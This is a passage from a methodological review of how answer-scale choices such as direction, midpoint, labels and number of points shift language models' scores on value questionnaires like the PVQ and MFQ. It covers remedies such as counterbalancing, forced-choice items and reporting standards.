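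In the same study, reversing the answers was about as disruptive as rewriting the question. Paraphrasing the question left results unchanged for 36% of the questions, and replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard left them unchanged for 40%.

Combining a paraphrase with a reversal left the answers to 28% of questions unchanged. If the two changes had affected questions independently, only about 18% would have stayed the same. The answers to some questions may change under almost any new layout, while others stay the same under most of them.

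Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a clearer difference between the effects of answer order and wording. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and tests of sexism and racism, with each item in a separate prompt and five runs per model. They rephrased the items, reversed the list of answers, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Across the three tests, the models' answers were acceptably consistent when wording or punctuation changed slightly, but much less consistent when the list was reversed. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were especially inconsistent.

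In their example of a reversed list, each digit keeps its meaning, so the result suggests that the position of the answers affects scores, rather than their numbers. The contrast with the World Values Survey may come from how the questions were reworded. Jung and colleagues changed only the item and checked by hand that it kept its original meaning, while the World Values Survey paraphrases sometimes reword the whole question, including its description of the answer scale.

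### Putting the two effects on one scale

Shares of unchanged answers don't show how far scores move, but some results can be converted to normalised scores. Changing the scale's direction lowers Gemma 4's care and fairness scores on the Norwegian MFQ-30 by 0.11 and 0.09, compared with the shift of about 0.20 that *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports for a small model on the World Values Survey.

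The midpoint takes more arithmetic. Averaged over the nine models, answers were 0.29 points closer to the centre on five-point scales than on four-point ones. A four-point scale has three steps from end to end and a five-point scale has four. If the average distance from the centre is d on the four-point scale, the normalised distance shrinks by

d/3 − (d − 0.29)/4 = d/12 + 0.07

The distance d must be at least 0.29, because the second distance can't be negative, and at most 1.5, which is the distance from the centre to an end. The shift is therefore between 0.10 and 0.20. This assumes that Rupprecht and colleagues measured each distance from the centre of its own scale.

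By this rough calculation, the effects of reversal and the midpoint are about the same size, but they distort a value profile differently. Centring would remove most of the shift that reversal caused in Gemma 4's scores, but it can't undo a pull toward the centre of the scale. Both effects therefore matter for raw scores, while the midpoint may be the bigger problem for centred scores, unless the model misreads reversed digits, as Qwen3-8B may have done.

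### The evidence on each choice

The effects in this table are changes in normalised score unless it says otherwise.

| Choice | Best evidence | Instrument | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | Jo and colleagues; Merzlyakova and colleagues | text rating; opinion statements | 0.128 between whole-number scales of 3 to 21 points; little change from four points upward on opinions | moderate that very short scales differ, low for five, six or seven points |
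| Signed digits | Jo and colleagues | text rating | 0.085, with the largest effect on toxicity | moderate for one-sided scales |
| Digits or letters | Huang and colleagues | personality inventory | at most 0.04 on average, for GPT-3.5 | low |
| Direction | Andersen and Dichas; *Beyond Marginal Distributions* | MFQ-30; World Values Survey | 0.09 to 0.11 for two of Gemma 4's scores; about 0.20 for Phi-3-mini | high that it matters, low for the size |
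| Neutral midpoint | Rupprecht and colleagues | World Values Survey | roughly 0.10 to 0.20 toward the centre | moderate that it matters, low for the size |
| "Don't know" option | Rupprecht and colleagues | World Values Survey | answers changed on 46% of questions | low, because models differ widely |

The evidence is strongest for scale direction, which affected answers on a moral questionnaire, an opinion survey and personality tests. Direction is therefore the choice most likely to matter, though its effect may not be the largest. The midpoint could be just as important, but nobody seems to have tested it on the PVQ or the MFQ. The choice between five, six and seven points probably matters less than direction or the midpoint. Labels are the hardest to rank, because the small average in the table could hide strong preferences that cancel out, and the large word effects in Huang's experiment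 came from yes-or-no questions.

The sizes of the score changes in the second-to-last column also come from different models, so ranking the scale choices by size would partly reflect differences between the models. Most of the midpoint and direction results come from small or old models, while the text ratings come from models released in 2026.

### An experiment that could rank the choices

No published study appears to have varied all four choices together on the PVQ or the MFQ. Andersen and Dichas combined scale direction with the number of items per prompt. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gave the PVQ in two orders, but only with answers in words. Ahnert and colleagues crossed two kinds of label with two orders, but on political surveys.

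A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of its factors, could fill the gap in evidence about which scale choices change scores most. Because adding a neutral answer also adds a scale point, the experimenter would vary the number of non-neutral answers and, separately, whether the scale includes a neutral one.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Answers that take a side | four or six |
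| Neutral answer | absent or present |
| Labels | digits with words, letters with words, or words only |
| Order of the list | low end first or high end first |
| Label of the low end | first digit or letter, or last (doesn't apply to words only) |

The first two factors give scales of four, five, six and seven points. Digits and letters each allow four layouts and words alone allow two, so each of the four scales has ten layouts, for a total of 40 conditions. The last two factors separate an answer's position from its digit, which many earlier experiments on direction did not do.

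The PVQ-RR would need a balanced answer scale for this, with the neutral answer in the middle. The official unbalanced scale should be a 41st condition, to link the results to published scores. Only the agreement half of the MFQ-30 is suitable, because the relevance scale is one-sided and has no natural place for a neutral answer.

With ten runs per item, the 57 PVQ-RR items would take 57 × 41 × 10 = 23,370 calls for each model. The agreement half of the MFQ-30, with 15 scored items and one attention item, would add 16 × 40 × 10 = 6,400 calls. Ten models would need 297,700 calls, less than a quarter of the 1.35 million in Huang's experiment on moral dilemmas.

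The analysis should separate a change in the overall level of the scores from a change in the profile. If s and s′ are a value's normalised scores on two scales that differ in one factor, then

level = average of (s′ − s) over all values

profile change = average of |(s′ − s) − level| over all values

Suppose a new scale lowers benevolence, self-direction and security by 0.10 each and power by 0.02. The level falls by 0.08 and the profile change is 0.03. Centring would remove the level change but not the profile change. When averaging over models, the experimenter should ignore the sign of the level change, because otherwise the opposite biases that Meyer and colleagues found in different models would cancel.

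Ranking the scale choices fairly requires two corrections. The experimenter can estimate the change due to noise by comparing the first five runs of a condition with the last five. Adding an answer option also renumbers the others, so the experimenter should calculate how far the scores would have moved if the model had kept choosing the same words. Only movement beyond both amounts is a reaction to the scale.

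## Ways to make value scores depend less on the scale

Few researchers can give every model a questionnaire in 41 layouts, but most can manage two. The usual remedy is therefore counterbalancing, which means asking every item in both scale directions and averaging the answers. This removes one kind of bias completely but can hide another, so researchers need to compare the two sets of answers before averaging them.

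### Averaging over both directions

A constant lean of b toward high digits turns an underlying score of θ into θ + b in the normal direction and, after recoding, θ − b in the reversed one. Therefore

average = [(θ + b) + (θ − b)]/2 = θ

half the difference = [(θ + b) − (θ − b)]/2 = b

If a model scores 5.0 on benevolence with the scale in one direction and 3.8, after recoding, with the scale reversed, its underlying score is the average, 4.4, and its lean is half the difference, 0.6. The extra run provides a measure of response bias, which the PVQ's items can't provide because they are all forward-keyed. Unlike centring, averaging preserves the overall level of the scores.

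Averaging two runs cancels both a lean toward the last answer and a lean toward high digits only if the researcher reverses the order of the list and the meaning of the digits between runs. If only the digits change, a lean toward the last answer favours agreement in both runs, and if only the order changes, a lean toward high digits does the same. Reversing both doesn't show which lean the model had. A preference for a particular phrase, such as "strongly agree", remains in the average in every case because the phrase keeps its meaning.

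The lean must also be equally strong in both directions. Andersen and Dichas warn that their averaged profiles would otherwise be off-centre, for example if a model tends to pick one conspicuous label. With a lean of 0.8 towards high scores and 0.2 towards low scores, the average would be 0.3 too high.

The ends of the scale cause a smaller error. With a lean of 0.5, a model whose underlying benevolence score is 5.8 gets at most 6 in the normal direction and 5.3 in the other, for an average of 5.65. An underlying power score of 2.6 is still measured correctly. The measured gap between the two values is therefore 3.05 instead of 3.2, which is closer than the 2.9 the normal direction alone would have given.

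### When averaging hides the bias

Suppose a model answers 5 to every item, whatever the digits mean. It scores 5 when the scale runs in the normal direction and 2, after recoding, when the scale is reversed, so its average is 3.5. Any other digit gives the same result, because d and 7 − d always average 3.5. The model looks moderate, and on the PVQ it seems to endorse every value mildly.

Qwen2.5-1.5B behaved much like this when Andersen and Dichas let it write its answers, typically giving a 5 regardless of the item. If a model did so throughout the MFQ-30, which they score from 6 to 36 per foundation, it would score 30 on every foundation with the response scale in one direction and 12 with it in the other. Averaging the two gives 21, which is within a point of the Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity.

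Averaging can also distort the scores from a correct run. If a model answers correctly on the normal scale but still uses high digits for agreement on the reversed one, a benevolence score of 5.0 becomes 2.0 after recoding, and the average is again 3.5. If it makes this mistake on 30% of the reversed items, averaging shrinks every gap between values by 30%. For this reason, Andersen and Dichas averaged the scores only of models that passed their attention check in both directions.

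The PVQ has no attention checks, but comparing the two runs, one in each scale direction, can serve as one. After recoding, the ratings from the two runs should correlate positively across the 40 items of the PVQ-40. A strong negative correlation means that the model ignored the new meaning of the digits. If the raw ratings don't vary at all, the model gave the same digit for every item.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, documented the same failure on questions with two answers. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, some of them based on Schwartz's values or the moral foundations, and collected 40 one-letter answers to each. In half of the runs, they swapped which option was A and which was B. They then calculated P, the share of answers that favoured a given option, and summarised how decisive each model was:

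extremity = average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over all dilemmas

A model that always chooses the same option scores 1, and one that splits its choices evenly scores 0. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with each assignment of letters to options. It therefore chose each option equally often, and P was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model with no preference between them.

Won and colleagues call an item position-locked if a model's most frequent letter is the same under both assignments. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9, and these three models had the lowest extremity. Sonnet's result could be due to chance, because an indifferent model would meet the definition on about 34% of the dilemmas. Across the nine models, the share of locked items correlated with extremity at −0.986. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, since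 a locked item nearly always has a P close to 0.5.

Repeating the test under other settings produced better evidence. When the researchers enabled reasoning, DeepSeek's extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63, and its share of locked dilemmas fell from 100% to 22%. Opus's extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when they replaced a command-line client with Anthropic's plain API, with reasoning off both times. They claim only that the low figures can't be read as neutrality, not that the higher ones are the models' true values. Clear disagreements are more trustworthy, because if two models strongly favour opposite options, neither is likely to be locked on that item.

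For a rating scale, the equivalent check is to compare the raw digits a model gives on the original and reversed scales. On a six-point scale, a model that answers consistently by meaning never repeats a digit, because reversal turns 5 into 2 and 3 into 4. A repeated 3 or 4 may reflect only a one-point change in the answer, but a repeated 1, 2, 5 or 6 suggests that the model is responding to the digit rather than its meaning. On the five-point scale of the MFQ-2, a repeated 3 is consistent because 3 is the midpoint in both directions.

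*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models choose to act, shows why the bias is worth reporting separately. It tested 16 models with a yes-or-no question and three rewordings that reversed the question's polarity. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B had seemed cautious, but their verdicts flipped under all three rewordings because they preferred the word "No". Seven other models kept the same verdict throughout. Averaging over all the wordings would have hidden this difference.

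### Reversing the scale on half the items

Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale on only half of a questionnaire's items. This would create the contrast that reverse-keyed items provide, without requiring new items. They describe the idea as untested.

If the two sets of items measure the value equally well, the formulas for forward- and reverse-keyed items apply, with a midpoint of 3.5: θ = 3.5 + (N − R)/2 and b = (N + R)/2 − 3.5. Here N is the mean rating on the normal scale and R is the mean raw rating on the reversed one.

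This takes half as many calls as asking every item twice, but the estimate of b is less reliable because it compares different items. Suppose an unbiased model would rate one benevolence item 5 and another 4. If the researcher reverses the scale for the second item, the raw ratings are 5 and 3. The formulas give the correct average of 4.5, but they also give a lean of 0.5 that doesn't exist.

An uneven split is worse than reversing no items. The PVQ-RR has three items per value, so a researcher might reverse one benevolence item and two power items. After recoding, a lean of b adds b/3 to the benevolence score and subtracts b/3 from the power score. A lean of 0.6 therefore raises benevolence by 0.4 points relative to power. Centring can't correct this, though it would have removed the lean entirely if every item ran in the same direction. The MFQ-30 and MFQ-2 have six items per foundation,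 which divide evenly, but the PVQ-RR needs another run with the opposite assignment, so reversing items no longer saves a run.

The method also assumes that models interpret reversed items correctly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that every model distinguished forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than people did. It attributes this mainly to models misreading reversed and negated items rather than to a general tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues' formulas would count these misreadings as response bias. Reversing the scale avoids negated sentences, but the model must still apply the digits' new meanings, which Qwen3-8B failed to do.

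A test of the proposal would need a separate conversation for each item, so that a model doesn't have to switch directions halfway through. It would also need a full set of answers in both directions for comparison.

### Reporting results from several scales

A researcher can report how much the scores vary across several reasonable scales instead of looking for one unbiased scale. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python tool that automates most of this work. The tool can reverse the order of the answers, add or remove a middle answer, drop "don't know", and label the answers with digits, letters or Roman numerals. It also has an interface for people who don't write code.

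In QSTN's example of a reversed scale, "1: Very important" becomes "1: Not important", so each label changes both its position in the list and its digit. Averaging over the two layouts cancels a model's preference for high digits and its preference for late positions. To tell which preference a model has, a researcher must add layouts that change only the digits or only the positions.

Testing extra layouts costs money, but asking all the questions in one prompt can reduce the cost. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models imitate 7,530 Americans answering 16 questions about their feelings toward social groups. Asking Llama-3.3-70B all the questions in one prompt took about 1 hour 35 minutes, compared with 3 hours 22 minutes for separate prompts, and matched the answers of population subgroups about 8% better. But the smallest Gemma model did better with separate prompts, and three of the six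 models that Andersen and Dichas tested gave no usable answers when one prompt contained many MFQ items.

Varying the layout across calls is usually more useful than repeating the same layout, because repeats reduce random variation but not bias caused by the layout. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment on judging text in which varying the answer order instead of adding repeats raised agreement with human judgments from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, at the same cost. In another analysis they cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

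For a value profile, the share of layouts in which one value outranks another is more informative than the range of each score. Suppose self-direction has centred scores from +0.3 to +0.7 across eight layouts and security has scores from +0.2 to +0.5. The ranges overlap, but self-direction could still rank higher in all eight layouts. Researchers should choose the layouts before seeing the results, since with eight layouts they have eight chances to find a profile they like. Even if one value ranks higher in every layout, the cause could be a bias that affects all of them, such as the model's preference for agreeable-sounding phrases.

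### Choices instead of ratings

In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent picks which of two statements fits them better. They can't choose both, so a general tendency to agree has no effect. If the statements are equally flattering, a tendency to give good-looking answers should matter less too.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, compared single personality statements with pairs matched for desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each trait is, then formed 30 pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. Nine models played 50 fictional people with known personalities, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly shifted scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated single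 statements, but for only four with the matched pairs.

Scores from the pairs matched the characters' intended personalities somewhat less closely, although most correlations were still at least 0.50. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The models also still answered on a rating scale, from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). A model that habitually answers 5 would favour the right-hand statement, so researchers would still need to swap the sides.

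Scoring is another difficulty. Suppose one model would rate benevolence 6 and power 4, and another would rate them 3 and 1. Both choose benevolence, so counting their choices gives them the same score, and the difference in level disappears as it does with centring. Okada and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each statement a utility μ for the respondent and bases the answer on

η = (μ_right − μ_left)/√2

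Fitting this to many respondents and pairs can recover levels that a simple count loses. The study had 50 fictional people for each language model. If ten models answered as themselves, there would be only ten respondents.

Matching statements on social desirability may be harder for values than for personality. A statement about wanting to be rich is unlikely to be as socially desirable as one about helping friends. If a model favours benevolence partly because people approve of it, removing differences in desirability could also remove some of the preference the researcher wants to measure.

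Forced choice also has its own response biases. Didenko and colleagues cite a survey researcher's warning that it "may substitute one type of response effect for another". Examples include position lock and refusal. In the experiment by Won and colleagues, Opus declined to choose a letter in 10.3% of its answers through the plain interface. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found that the order of two options significantly affected choices in all 18 model configurations with enough valid data. Ten configurations favoured the first option and eight favoured the second. The median effect was about 2 percentage points, but the largest was nearly 16.

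Ratings and choices can still lead to similar conclusions. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, either choosing one of three ways to handle emotions or rating all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between the characters' personality traits and the model's answers had the same direction in both formats. However, the prompt gave the model a personality, so its answers may have been firmer than they would be on a value item with no persona.

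*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared PVQ-40 scores with choices about practical problems. Ten models chose among four actions, each representing a different Schwartz value, in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. The values they chose correlated at only 0.32 with their PVQ-40 scores. The correlation for 47 people was 0.41, so people also show a gap between ratings and choices.

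Rewording the prompt changed the models' PVQ-40 scores more than their choices of actions. The average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 9.3% for the scores and 2.5% for the choices. But the ten models' choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. Two language models had written the actions, and if the actions for some values sounded more sensible, every respondent would tend to pick them. Choices can therefore be very stable without revealing much about an individual model.

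### Does a stable score predict what a model writes?

Another approach is to avoid self-description. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares the PVQ with the probabilities that eight open-weight models give to possible replies to users. The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five replies each. In earlier research, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, and researchers used these ratings and the people's questionnaire scores to identify which values each reply was associated with.

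For each query, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of all replies linked to a value. They then averaged these results over the queries to get the model's score for that value. This method uses no rating scale, so no digits, midpoint or scale direction can bias the answers. The researchers compared the resulting order of the ten values with the orders from the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21, both averaged over two scale directions.

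The table lists their results alongside those of the studies that compared ratings with choices or free text. A correlation of 1 means that two methods give the same profile.

| Methods compared | Models or configurations | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 8 | 0.74 | *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* |
| PVQ-40 and reply probabilities | 8 | 0.31 | the same |
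| PVQ-21 and reply probabilities | 8 | 0.28 | the same |
| Ratings of replies and choices between them | 17 | 0.73 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Ratings of replies and the model's own text | 17 | 0.43 | the same |
| PVQ-40 and the model's own text | 14 | 0.04 | the same |
| PVQ-40 and choices of action | 10 | 0.32 | *Knowing But Not Doing* |

The 0.74 is evidence of stability, meaning that a similar measurement gives a similar result. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since the PVQ-21 is a shortened version of the PVQ and shares content with the PVQ-40. Stability does not establish validity, which is whether the score measures the values that guide a model's behaviour. The 0.31 suggests that a model's PVQ-40 ranking only weakly predicts which replies it would favour, even though averaging over both directions of the scale had already removed any constant digit bias.

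The problem could also lie in the reply probabilities. Replies linked to the same value had log-probabilities almost as scattered as those of randomly grouped replies, so these profiles may contain little information about values. Longer replies also tend to have lower probabilities, although the gap between 0.74 and 0.31 remained significant after a correction for length. People's PVQ-21 scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the dataset contains information about values, but it is less certain that a model's probabilities capture it.

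The researchers think that models can tell what questionnaire items measure. Seven of the models identified the values that PVQ-40 items measure fairly well, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.69, compared with 0.09 for the replies. Models could therefore rate all the benevolence items alike because they recognise the topic. When the researchers rewrote the PVQ-40 to make its topics less obvious, the ratings of items for the same value became less alike in five of eight models, but the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

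*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* provides stronger evidence on validity because people rated the models' behaviour. Its questionnaire about habits such as caution and wordiness was highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93 on every factor. Yet the average correlation between its scores and the human ratings was only .09. About half of the original rating items were reverse-keyed, so a simple tendency to choose high numbers is unlikely to explain the reliability.

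Free text isn't a neutral standard either, because the results depend on how it is scored. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same texts with five automated methods, and two of these agreed on the most prominent value in only 31% of cases. None of their comparisons between profiles had enough usable text to meet their preset standard, so the correlations in the table are exploratory.

### What to report about the scale

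A study that gives a value questionnaire to a language model should report:

- the complete answer list as the model saw it, including the order, digits and verbal anchors, and any departure from the official scale;
- how the researchers obtained each rating, with the model version, access method, temperature and reasoning setting;
- how many answers were refusals, "don't know" or invalid, and how these affected the scores;
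- the recoding formula for each reversed layout, and whether the list, the digits or both changed;
- the scores from each layout before averaging, as *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) recommends by example, keeping results for each assignment of labels;
- the share of items with the same raw digit in both directions, and the correlation between the recoded ratings;
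- raw and centred scores, with the share of layouts that preserve each important difference between values;
- any comparison with choices or written replies, reported separately from the questionnaire scores.
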